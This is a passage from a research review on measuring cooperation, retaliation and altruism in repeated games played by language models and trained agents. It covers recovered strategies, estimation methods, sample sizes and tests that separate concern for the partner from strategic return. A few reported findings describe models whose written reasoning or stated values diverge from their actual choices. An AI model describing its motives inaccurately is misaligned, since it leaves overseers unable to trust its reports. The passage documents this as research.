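| Forgiveness | How often the agent cooperates again once it has retaliated and its partner has cooperated | p_DC |
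| Exploitability | How much a partner can gain at the agent's expense by defecting | Depends on all five |
| Payoff | Points per round for each player | Depends on both strategies |

Researchers also use "forgiveness" to mean cooperating right after the partner defects, without waiting for the partner to make up for it. The probability of doing this is p_CD, which is zero for tit-for-tat and positive for generous tit-for-tat. A report should give both numbers.

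Exploitability depends on what the partner could have earned by cooperating. In the running example at c = 1, a partner who always defects earns 12 points against always cooperate, 6.86 against win-stay, lose-shift or Forgiver, and 3 against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation would earn it 8, so defecting earns more only against always cooperate. At c = 2, mutual cooperation earns only 4, so defecting also earns more against win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver.

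Some measures change with the length of the game. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) scores an agent as nice in a game if it is not the first to defect. If an agent defects by accident in 1% of its moves and its partner always cooperates, it fails this test in 4% of four-round games but in 63% of 100-round games. First-round cooperation avoids this problem because it counts only one move per game.

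Estimating a conditional rate also requires enough occasions. An agent's retaliation rate is undefined if its partners never defect, and unreliable if they defect only three times. Reports should give the number of occasions beside each rate.

### What one mistake does

A mistake puts cooperative players in a situation they would otherwise never reach. Suppose two players have been cooperating and player A defects once by accident. The table shows what happens next, with A's move first.

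| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay, lose-shift players |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | D, C | D, C |
| 1 round later | C, D | D, D |
| 2 rounds later | D, C | C, C |
| 3 rounds later | C, D | C, C |
| Expected points from the mistake onwards (c = 1, δ = 0.75) | 5.14 and 2.86 | 7.50 and 3.50 |

Without the mistake, each player would have expected 8 points, so the tit-for-tat pair loses 8 points in total and the win-stay, lose-shift pair loses 5.

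In a long game with rare mistakes, a tit-for-tat pair moves between mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the alternation shown in the table. A mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection starts the alternation, and a mistake during the alternation is equally likely to lead to either of the other two patterns. The pair therefore spends half its time alternating and a quarter in each of the other patterns, which gives a cooperation rate of 50% and 1 point a round at c = 1. Two coin-tossers get the same cooperation rate and score. A win-stay, lose-shift pair that makes mistakes in 1% of its moves still cooperates about 97% of the time.

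An experimenter can replace one of the agent's moves with a defection mid-game and record whether and how soon cooperation returns.

### Asking for a move after every history

The most direct way to recover a strategy is to ask the agent what it would do in each situation it can distinguish. A memory-one strategy takes five questions. If the agent can respond to the last two rounds, there are 21 situations: the first round, four possible histories in the second round, and 16 after that. With three rounds of memory there are 85.

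The 50 answers per question that Pal and colleagues collected from each of their five models, using the usual payoffs, imply these strategies:

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
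| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | Generous tit-for-tat |

With the strategies written out, the researchers could calculate how each would do against any other, including ones the models had never played against. If the game never ends, all five strategies are partners, so two players who both use the same one are in equilibrium. If there is even a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria. Claude's strategy, Forgiver, fails because a player who always defects against it earns 5 points and 1 point in turn. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so defecting is better whenever the game might end.

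The strategies did not differ much in tournaments against one another. In this condition GPT-5 finished first, 0.0001 points ahead of Claude in second, with both totals nearly 15. Almost all the pairs cooperated throughout, so the tournament hardly tested how the models would respond to a defection.

Asking about only one round of history can also miss part of the strategy. Claude always cooperated after exploiting its partner when the prompt described only the last round. In a later experiment, the prompt described the last two rounds, and Claude cooperated after exploiting its partner only if the partner had exploited it in the round before that.

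This changes what should happen after a mistake, although two copies of Claude would not return to mutual cooperation under either set of answers. If they followed the one-round answers, they would alternate like tit-for-tat players and average 2.5 points a round. If they followed the two-round answers, which were unanimous in every situation, each copy would cooperate in only one round out of four, and they would average 1.75 points.

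### How the recovered strategies change with length and cost

In the experiments so far, the prompt specified only that the game would last several rounds. Pal and colleagues then told the models that the game would end after each round with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at all four values, though only just at 0.5. A selfish player could therefore keep cooperating, as long as it was not too forgiving.

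- Claude played Forgiver at every value, although it was never an equilibrium.
- Llama switched from a generous strategy to grim trigger as soon as the prompt gave a stopping probability. Its strategy was an equilibrium at all four values.
- GPT-4o stayed between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and its strategy was an equilibrium except at 0.5.
- GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after exploiting its partner, doing so 43 times out of 50 at 0.01 and 9 times at 0.5. Its strategy was never an equilibrium.
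- Gemini cooperated less in the first round as the probability rose. At 0.5, the paper's raw counts put its rate at 20% and its table of fitted strategies at 46%. Its strategy was not an equilibrium at any value.

The researchers varied the cost in a donation game with b = 10, using every whole number from 0 to 10. They added the cost to every payoff, so the payoff was always 10 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone. The next table shows the switch point in three situations, calculated from the researchers' counts.

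| Model | First round | After both defected | After exploiting the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | At least 10 | 9 | At least 10 |
| Gemini | 7 | 1 | Never mostly cooperated |
| GPT-4o | At least 10 | 1 | Never mostly cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama | At least 10 | 8 | At least 10 |

As the cost of cooperating rose, most of the models changed how they responded to defection well before they changed how they started the game. This would be hard to see in an experiment that paired each model with a copy of itself. If the copies followed these strategies in a four-round game, those of every model except Gemini would cooperate in more than 90% of their moves at any cost up to 9.

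Llama's answers also varied erratically with the cost of cooperating. After its partner had exploited it, it cooperated 43 out of 50 times when the cost was 1, 5 times when the cost was 5, and 47 times when the cost was 10, even though cooperating at that cost no longer increased the total payoff.

Forgiver is an equilibrium in a donation game if c is at most δb/(1 + δ). With b = 10 and a 1% chance of stopping, the limit is 4.97, and Claude's strategy was indeed an equilibrium at costs up to 4 but not at 5. At a cost of 9, 90% of a million random memory-one opponents earned more against Claude's strategy than that strategy would earn against a copy of itself. GPT-4o's strategy was an equilibrium at every cost up to 8. In the running example, the limit for Forgiver is 1.29, the same as for win-stay, lose-shift.

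Pal and colleagues also had the models play games of exactly ten rounds, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. In all of its games, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. The other four models cooperated to the end, although defecting in a known last round earns more whatever the partner does.

Claude and GPT-4o could recognize this incentive in a simpler setting. In a single-round game with no further interaction, they and GPT-5 defected all 50 times, Gemini defected 42 times and Llama never did. The last round of a repeated game has the same payoffs, but it follows nine rounds of cooperation. The models may not have treated it as final, or they may have been reciprocating their partners' cooperation. The next section discusses this distinction.

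### Fitting known strategies to a record of play

An experimenter can't ask hypothetical questions of every agent, and an agent's answers may differ from what it does in a full game. Strategy frequency estimation works from the moves it actually made. The experimenter lists candidate strategies, works out what each would have done in every round given the history so far, and compares this with the record. The method allows for mistakes by assuming that a player departs from its strategy with probability ε in each round. If strategy k correctly predicts mₖ of n moves, the probability of the agent's moves under that strategy is

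(1 − ε)^(mₖ) ε^(n − mₖ).

Suppose the partner plays C C D C C C D C C C and the agent plays C C C D C C C D C D. Tit-for-tat predicts nine of the agent's ten moves. Always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift each predict seven, grim trigger predicts six, and always defect predicts three. With ε = 0.1, the record is 81 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under always cooperate, and 729 times as likely as under grim trigger.

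For each player in a group, the method multiplies the probability of the player's record under each strategy by φₖ, the share of players using that strategy, and adds the products. It then searches for the shares and the value of ε that make all the players' records together most likely. The result might be that 60% of players use tit-for-tat and 40% always defect.

The method can choose only among the strategies on the list, and the partners have to play in ways that show which one the agent is using. If nobody defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate predict the same moves, so no number of rounds can distinguish them.

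Fontana and colleagues applied a version of this method to three early models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random, at each of several set rates. Llama 3 was closest to grim trigger at every rate, and cooperated in less than 30% of its moves unless its partner always cooperated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to grim trigger against less cooperative partners, but closest to the always-cooperate strategy when the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time. In this version the strategy scores need not add up to 1, so they measure similarity to each strategy rather than shares of a population.

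Some of these labels are unreliable when the partner moves at random. If the partner cooperates 60% of the time, it first defects after 2.5 rounds on average, and from then on grim trigger and always defect make the same moves. The two strategies can therefore be distinguished only in the first few of the 100 rounds.

The experimenter can check one method against the other by asking for the agent's move in every situation, using the answers to predict its moves in real games, and looking for situations where the predictions fail. Frequent failures suggest that the agent remembers more than the experimenter assumed when writing the questions, or that it responds differently to a history it is told about than to one it has played.

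### When partners change

Agents outside the laboratory may meet a new partner each time, who can't reciprocate later. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this situation with repeated play and two other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each model to maximize its own points. Every combination of models, including copies of the same model, played each game three times.

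The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. The prisoner's dilemma was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, equivalent to c = 1.5 in the running example. The researchers tested each game in six conditions:

- In the single game, the models played once.
- With repetition, they kept the same partners and each round led to another with probability 0.8.
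- In two reputation conditions, they met new partners each round and saw their partners' recent moves. One version also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- With mediation, the models proposed and voted on a mediator, a published rule that plays for everyone who delegates to it. A good one cooperates if all the players delegate and defects otherwise.
- With contracts, they proposed and voted on payments between players that depended on their moves.

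The scores in the next table are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this score equals the cooperation rate, because each cooperative move adds one point to the players' total. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Condition | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma only | All four games after selection |
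|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own moves | 0.32 | 0.41 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.36 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

In single games, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others exploited it. In the prisoner's dilemma it averaged 0.72 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual defection.

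Changing partners cut cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 77% to 41% or less, even though cooperation was still an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation in all of these conditions except the single game, if future rounds are likely enough and the players can see enough of the past.

The models used reputations poorly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet. The fuller record should in theory help, because it shows whether a partner defected selfishly or to punish a defector, but the models cooperated less when they had it.

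When the models saw only their partners' own moves, raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 54% to 32%, although theory predicts an increase. When the models kept the same partner throughout, it made little difference.

The high scores for contracts do not show that the models would give up more to cooperate. If a contract makes a defector give its partner 2 points, a player who defects gains 1 point from the game but loses 2 under the contract. Cooperating then leaves the player better off, so the game no longer measures how much the player would give up to cooperate. The results after selection reflect a change in the mix of models. Those that did well with each other took over, but no individual model became more cooperative during the simulation.

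### What counts as one observation

Because moves within a game are not independent, ten games of 100 rounds give much less information than 1,000 separate moves would. If moves in the same game have a correlation of ρ and each game has m moves, the effective number of observations is about

total moves/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, these 1,000 moves give about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the cooperation rate is 50%, the margin of error is 22 percentage points, whereas treating every move as independent would give 3 points.

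The safest approach is to calculate one number for each independent unit and compare those numbers. For agents that learn together, the unit is a pair trained from its own random start. A thousand test games with one trained pair give a precise measurement of that pair but little evidence about what the training method usually produces. If the experimenter trains ten agents separately and tests each with every other, the 45 pairings still involve only ten independent agents, since each one appears in nine pairings.

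For a language model, the unit of observation is a complete run that starts with an empty context. Huynh and colleagues count a whole six-player game as one observation because all six players respond to the same history. When partners change every round, one defection can affect later rounds through the players' records, so the unit is the entire group of players who might meet.

When Pal and colleagues repeated a question to a language model, they used settings that make its output nearly deterministic. Fifty identical answers therefore show that the model responds consistently to one prompt, but not that it would give the same answer if the prompt were reworded.

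## Telling unselfish behaviour from strategic cooperation

In the experiments by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in the last round of ten-round games but defected every time in single-round games. In both cases, cooperating meant fewer points for the model, and its partner had no later round in which to respond. A model that gave enough weight to its partner's points would have cooperated in both, and one that gave weight only to its own would have defected in both. A cooperative move that lowers the player's own score has at least five possible explanations, and an experimenter can test each by changing one feature of the game.

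| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner's payoff | A single round at several costs | The agent cooperates until the cost is too high for what the partner gains |
| Expected return | A known last round, or a partner who cannot reciprocate | The agent stops cooperating |
| Learned norm or habit | A version in which cooperating costs something and helps nobody | The agent still cooperates |
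| Obedience to instructions | The same game with the instruction removed or reversed | The agent's choices change with the instruction |
| Misunderstanding | Questions about the payoffs and the number of rounds left, and a zero-cost condition | The agent answers wrongly, or defects when helping is free |

### Measuring concern in a single round

Suppose an agent weights its partner's points by *a* and its own by 1. In a single round of the donation game, it cooperates if *ab* is greater than *c*. With *b* = 3, an agent that cooperates at *c* = 1.5 but not at *c* = 2 has a value of *a* between 0.5 and 0.67.

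In the repeated game, the agent also has a selfish reason to cooperate. If its partner plays grim trigger, each round of mutual cooperation is worth (1 + a)(b − c) to the agent. Defecting in the first round earns it b and costs its partner c, which is worth b − ac, and neither earns anything afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

(1 + a)(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b − ac, which simplifies to c ≤ b(a + δ)/(1 + aδ).

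| Weight on the partner's points (a) | Highest cost in a single round | Highest cost against grim trigger, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At the five costs in the running example, a wholly selfish agent has a switch point of 2 in the repeated game, and every other agent in the table has a switch point of 2.5. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the repeated game about how much an agent cares, while the limit in a single round rises steadily with a.

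The two switch points can also show that neither concern for the other player nor expected return explains an agent's cooperation. If an agent accepts no cost in a single round but accepts a cost of 2.5 in the repeated game, that cost is above the selfish limit of 2.25, and the agent has shown no concern that could make up the difference. It may be following a habit or have misjudged the length of the game.

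Experimenters should measure the weight a in the same kind of game whose results they want to explain. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated it in two ways for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models took 15 standard or newly designed tests, many of which involve choosing between ways of dividing money. They also played three social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds, against scripted partners whose rules were given in the prompt.

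A player that gives little may care little about others, but it may also plan only one round ahead, repeat its last move or choose carelessly. Abels and colleagues estimated these tendencies together with the preferences, so that a mistake would not automatically count as selfishness. In the one-off tests, the models gave their partner's money about the same weight as their own (a = 1 means equal weight), but in all three dilemmas the weight was close to zero.

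The difference remained in the last round, where planning ahead no longer matters. All three models earned more for themselves in that round than expected from the one-off tests. An agent that divides money generously when asked may therefore show little concern for others when the same trade-off appears inside a game.

### Cooperation in a known last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across generations, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

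The range pools ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, although one of Affonso's figures labels it as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The models at the two ends also faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, once each per game, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. But the difference in opponents probably explains little of the gap, because after a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

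The prompts stated the total number of rounds. Affonso identifies three patterns in the ten-round games, which he calls terminal cooperation, strategic exploitation and unconditional defection:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | Cooperates to the end |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | Defects in the last round |
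| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | Defects throughout |

Some models fell between these patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate, for example, dropped from 60.9% in round 9 to 32.2% in round 10. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds.

Affonso suggests that models like Claude Opus 4.6 pursue cooperation for its own sake, as a terminal value. They mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. But he concedes that they may not apply backward induction to these choices, although defecting in the last round requires only its first step.

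Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9. We would expect this if it valued cooperation for its own sake, but also if it applied its usual rule without considering how many rounds were left.

Claude Opus 4.6's responses to its partners count against one version of the terminal-value reading, in which an agent gives its partner's points a fixed weight relative to its own. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and its partner gains 3, so it would need a weight above 2/3 to cooperate. If the partner defects, the agent gives up only 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so a weight above 1/4 is enough. An agent with a fixed weight should therefore be at least as willing to cooperate with a partner it expects to defect as with one it expects to cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after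 its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, which looks more like reciprocity or a sense of fairness.

Those two rates cover the whole game, and even a caring agent has a strategic reason to retaliate in the earlier rounds. Splitting only the last-round choices by what the partner did in round 9 would avoid this problem, because retaliation can no longer influence the partner. The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many rounds remain and whether the partner can still respond. If the model answers correctly and still cooperates, a mistake about when the game ends does not explain its cooperation. If it defects in a single-round game with the same payoffs, its cooperation depends on having played with the partner before, which fits reciprocity better than concern for the partner.

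Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gives evidence from smaller models for the rival reading. He had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play a four-player public goods game in which contributing a token cost the giver 0.6 and gave the other three players 1.2 between them. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Yet when the prompt announced the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five sampling temperatures, so it responded to the type of game but not to its position in it. Affonso's Claude models are much more capable and may well have tracked their position.

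Some agents cooperate strategically. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fitted an altruism weight to an agent's choices in each round of a game with a known end. The weight shrank as the end approached and was zero in the last round, when the agent made the choice that earned it the most. What looked like altruism in earlier rounds was the agent's interest in future rounds.

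A last-round test also requires the agent to know that it is playing the last round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and kept cooperating in about 90% of their choices to the end. The paper corrects its first version, which compared this result with the backward-induction prediction even though the prompts never told the models how long the game would last.

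### Habit, obedience and misunderstanding

A model may cooperate because the prompt resembles text in which cooperating is the right answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives a clear example. Models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, with the actions named Cooperate and Defect. Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round when they had to answer immediately, although the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

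Changing the size of the payoffs did not break this pattern, but replacing the two action names with neutral labels did. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, none of the models cooperated consistently in any social dilemma. If the models had been weighing their partner's points against their own, the new labels should have made no difference. Reasoning step by step also led Llama-3-70B to defect almost always. The effect of action names cannot explain Affonso's results, because his prompts used pairs of letters such as J and F.

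An experimenter can also test for habit by making cooperation useless. If b is 0 and c is 1, an agent that cooperates gives up a point and nobody gains. Neither concern for others nor expected return would justify this, so the agent must be following a habit, obeying an instruction or misreading the game. Huynh and colleagues tested this with a condition that had no risk of catastrophe, and four of their five models still contributed.

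Instructions can make a model appear to have nearly any preference. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about their own payoff, the models' choices in the games gave the partner's payoff an estimated 5% of the weight on average. When told to care only about the partner's payoff, they gave it 93%. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities cooperated fully both in single rounds and in the last round of repeated games. Most other pairings cooperated less in the last round than in a single round, so the two are not equivalent. In the last round, the agents may still be retaliating for earlier defections.

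In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in a simulated city where moving house could benefit the mover but lower everyone's total satisfaction. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models consistently favoured the total, even when this reduced their own satisfaction, while o1-mini and o3-mini favoured their own satisfaction by default. But the prompt told every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total. The models may therefore differ in how they interpreted that instruction, rather than in how unselfishly they would behave without it.

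The reverse instruction is common too. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* has a useful condition in which the partner changes every round and the model sees no history of its partner's play, so reciprocity is impossible. But the prompt tells the model to maximize its own points, so if the model defects, the experimenter cannot tell whether it lacks concern for its partner or is following the instruction.

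Comprehension questions are the most direct check for misunderstanding. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) notes that Fontana and colleagues asked their models such questions about the rules. The questions should cover the partner's payoffs as well as the agent's own, because an agent that misreads b will appear to care more or less about its partner than it does. If an agent with a weight of 0.25 reads b as 6 instead of 3, its switch point will be 1.5, and the experimenter will estimate its weight at 0.5.

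### Changing what happens inside the model

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. The recipient cannot reciprocate, so the first player has no reason to give in the hope of getting something back. Researchers have recently looked for the internal activity that makes a language model give in this game, and then altered that activity.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. When the prompt didn't describe its character, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish.

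The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 2,048 features whose activity differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then intervened in two ways:

- They kept the generous prompt but gave selected features the values they had under the selfish one. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of randomly chosen unclassified features from the selection lowered it by 0.6.
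- They combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it under a neutral prompt. Pushing towards the generous side moved the model's choices towards an equal split, and pushing the other way moved them towards giving nothing.

The same direction also affected the model's behaviour in games the researchers had not used to find it. In a trust game, one player sends money, which grows before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. The model sent 16.4% of its money without the intervention, 43.2% with the generous intervention and 2.8% with the selfish one. The intervention hardly changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles used as a control.

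Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, did a similar experiment with Qwen 2.5-7B. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated altruistic from non-altruistic answers to moral dilemmas. Adding it raised giving in the dictator game from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55. Subtracting it had weaker effects, and strong subtraction increased giving.

Unlike observed behaviour alone, these experiments show that particular internal activity causes the giving. The same activity affects several games, which is evidence that the giving isn't just a habit tied to one prompt. Internal evidence may also help distinguish concern for others from the expectation of a return. Sun and Zhang found a different direction for how generous the model expects others to be, and it changed the model's predictions about others more than the altruism direction did. An experimenter could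 change one and leave the other mostly alone.

However, the results don't establish that the activity represents concern for the other player. Zhang and colleagues found their features by comparing prompts that told the model what kind of person to be, so the features may represent playing a generous character. The results also fit a preference for equal shares. Giving a dollar in the dictator game costs the giver a dollar, so an agent that put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff wouldn't aim for half. It would give nothing if the weight were below 1 and everything if it were above 1.

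The ultimatum game gives similar evidence. The recipient can reject an offer, which leaves both players with nothing. An agent that cared only about the two players' money would therefore accept any positive offer, but the generous push made the model demand larger offers.

Sun and Zhang's results are also a reason to be careful with what models write about their choices. In one game, the model decided how much to pay a player it had harmed. The strongest push tripled the altruism score that another language model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only 50%. In several tests of forgiveness, the model sounded more forgiving while making less forgiving choices. The references to fairness in Claude's last-round reasoning are therefore weak evidence of why it cooperated.

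### Agents whose reward is known

An experimenter who trains an agent from scratch writes its reward function, and so knows whether it includes the partner's points. If the reward contains only the agent's own points, as it did for Weis and colleagues' models, the agent must either have learned to cooperate because doing so increased its own reward during training, or still cooperate because its learning was incomplete. The experimenter still needs to find out what the agent does where reciprocity is impossible.

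Cooperation in a single-round game is not evidence of concern for the other player if the agent has no input that tells it how long the game will last. A memory-one tit-for-tat policy without that input cooperates in a single-round game because it always cooperates in its first round. To make the test informative, the experimenter should give the agent the game's length as an input and train it on games of different lengths, including single rounds. An agent rewarded only for its own points should then learn to defect in single rounds.

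Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, add the partner's results to the agent's reward. An agent that receives half a point for each point its partner earns gives its partner's results a weight of 0.5, so training should preserve its single-round cooperation at any cost below 1.5. The agent's concern for its partner is real in the sense that it is part of what the agent learns to maximize, but it comes from the experimenter's choice of reward.

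Inequity aversion is another addition of this kind. In the version that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a player loses something for every point it is behind its partner and, usually less, for every point it is ahead. Call these weights e (for envy) and g (for guilt). If one player in the donation game cooperates and the other defects, the defector finishes b + c points ahead. The table shows the effect on rewards at b = 3 and c = 1:

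| Reward | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Cooperates alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Own points plus half the partner's | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion with g = 0.3 and e = 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | −3 | 0 |

An agent that receives half its partner's points does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. The inequity-averse agent does better by cooperating only if its partner also cooperates and g is at least c/(b + c), which is 0.25 here. Cooperating alone lowers its reward so much that it needs to be about 94% sure its partner will cooperate before it does so in a single round.

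A single round with simultaneous moves can therefore make an inequity-averse agent look selfish. Letting the agent see its partner's choice before it moves solves this problem. A selfish agent then always defects, an agent with enough concern for its partner always cooperates, and one with enough inequity aversion copies its partner. The same test would be useful for language models. Claude Opus 4.6's responses in Affonso's games would fit inequity aversion, although Abels and colleagues estimated near-zero weights on inequity aversion in the three models they tested without personas.

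Some agents may not bear a cost even when a social reward is added. In Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse groups, for example, the agents divided the cleaning unequally. The experimenter therefore still has to measure what each agent does.

### Whether choices reveal values

Economists often infer people's preferences from what they choose rather than what they say, an approach called revealed preference. Researchers disagree about whether this approach justifies saying that a language model has values.

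*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. In the study, 20 models chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. The models shared many preferences, such as explaining concepts over giving product recommendations. More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On this view, if an agent reliably sacrifices up to 1.5 points in single rounds to give its partner 3, saying that it values its partner's points at half its own simply summarises its behaviour.

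Asking models about their values does not seem to be a good alternative. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), the value rankings that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated were slightly negatively correlated with the rankings implied by their choices in written dilemmas. Both models were also more consistent in their choices than in their statements.

The main objection is that a choice depends on beliefs and mistakes as well as preferences. In the running example, an agent that cooperates at c = 2 could be completely selfish and believe that its partner plays grim trigger, or it could have a weight above 2/3 and expect nothing in return. Choices also change for reasons that should not affect a value. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models stopped cooperating when the labels changed, and several of Wang and colleagues' models strongly favoured an option because of its position,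 either first or second. Abels and colleagues found such different weights in one-off tests and in games that it is hard to say which, if either, is the model's value.

Researchers also disagree about which choices reveal preferences. Wang and colleagues exclude hypothetical choices because the model faces no consequences. By that standard, most cooperation experiments with language models do not measure revealed preferences, since the points have no effect after the game ends. An experimenter could meet the standard by making the agent do extra work for its partner. Long, tedious tasks would suit this purpose, because models in the same study tended to choose the shorter version of such tasks.

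Much of the dispute is about how widely a disposition must hold before it counts as a value. A practical test is whether a disposition measured in one game predicts choices in others. Abels and colleagues found that preferences and decision habits fitted in one game helped predict choices in the others, which supports talking about preferences within games, even though the one-off tests predicted poorly. In the running example, an agent with a single-round switch point of 1.5 should have a weight of about 0.5. In a single round of a three-player public goods game, it should then contribute when the multiplier is 1.8, where it loses 0.4 per unit contributed and the others gain 1.2. It should not contribute when the multiplier is 1.2, where it loses 0.6 per unit and the others gain 0.8. If it contributes equally often in both cases, the weight describes little beyond its play in the donation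 game.

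## Checking whether the result depends on memory, wording and training

Suppose an agent cooperates in 70% of its decisions at c = 1.5, but in only 30% after the experimenter rewrites the prompt as a list, with the same payoffs and partner. Both rates depend on the prompt as well as the agent. To find out how much of a result comes from the set-up, the experimenter can change one feature at a time and hold the payoffs, the partner and the continuation probability fixed. Researchers have used this method to vary how much of the game a language model can see, how its developers trained it, whether it reasons before answering, and how the prompt presents the game. Each of these changes has moved at least one model's cooperation rate by more than 30 percentage points.

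### How much of the game the model can see

A language model's only information about earlier rounds is what its prompt contains. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. Copies of each of seven open-weight models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a traveller's dilemma and a trust game for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked them to maximize their long-term points and reason step by step.

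Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the cooperation rates:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 36% | 21% |
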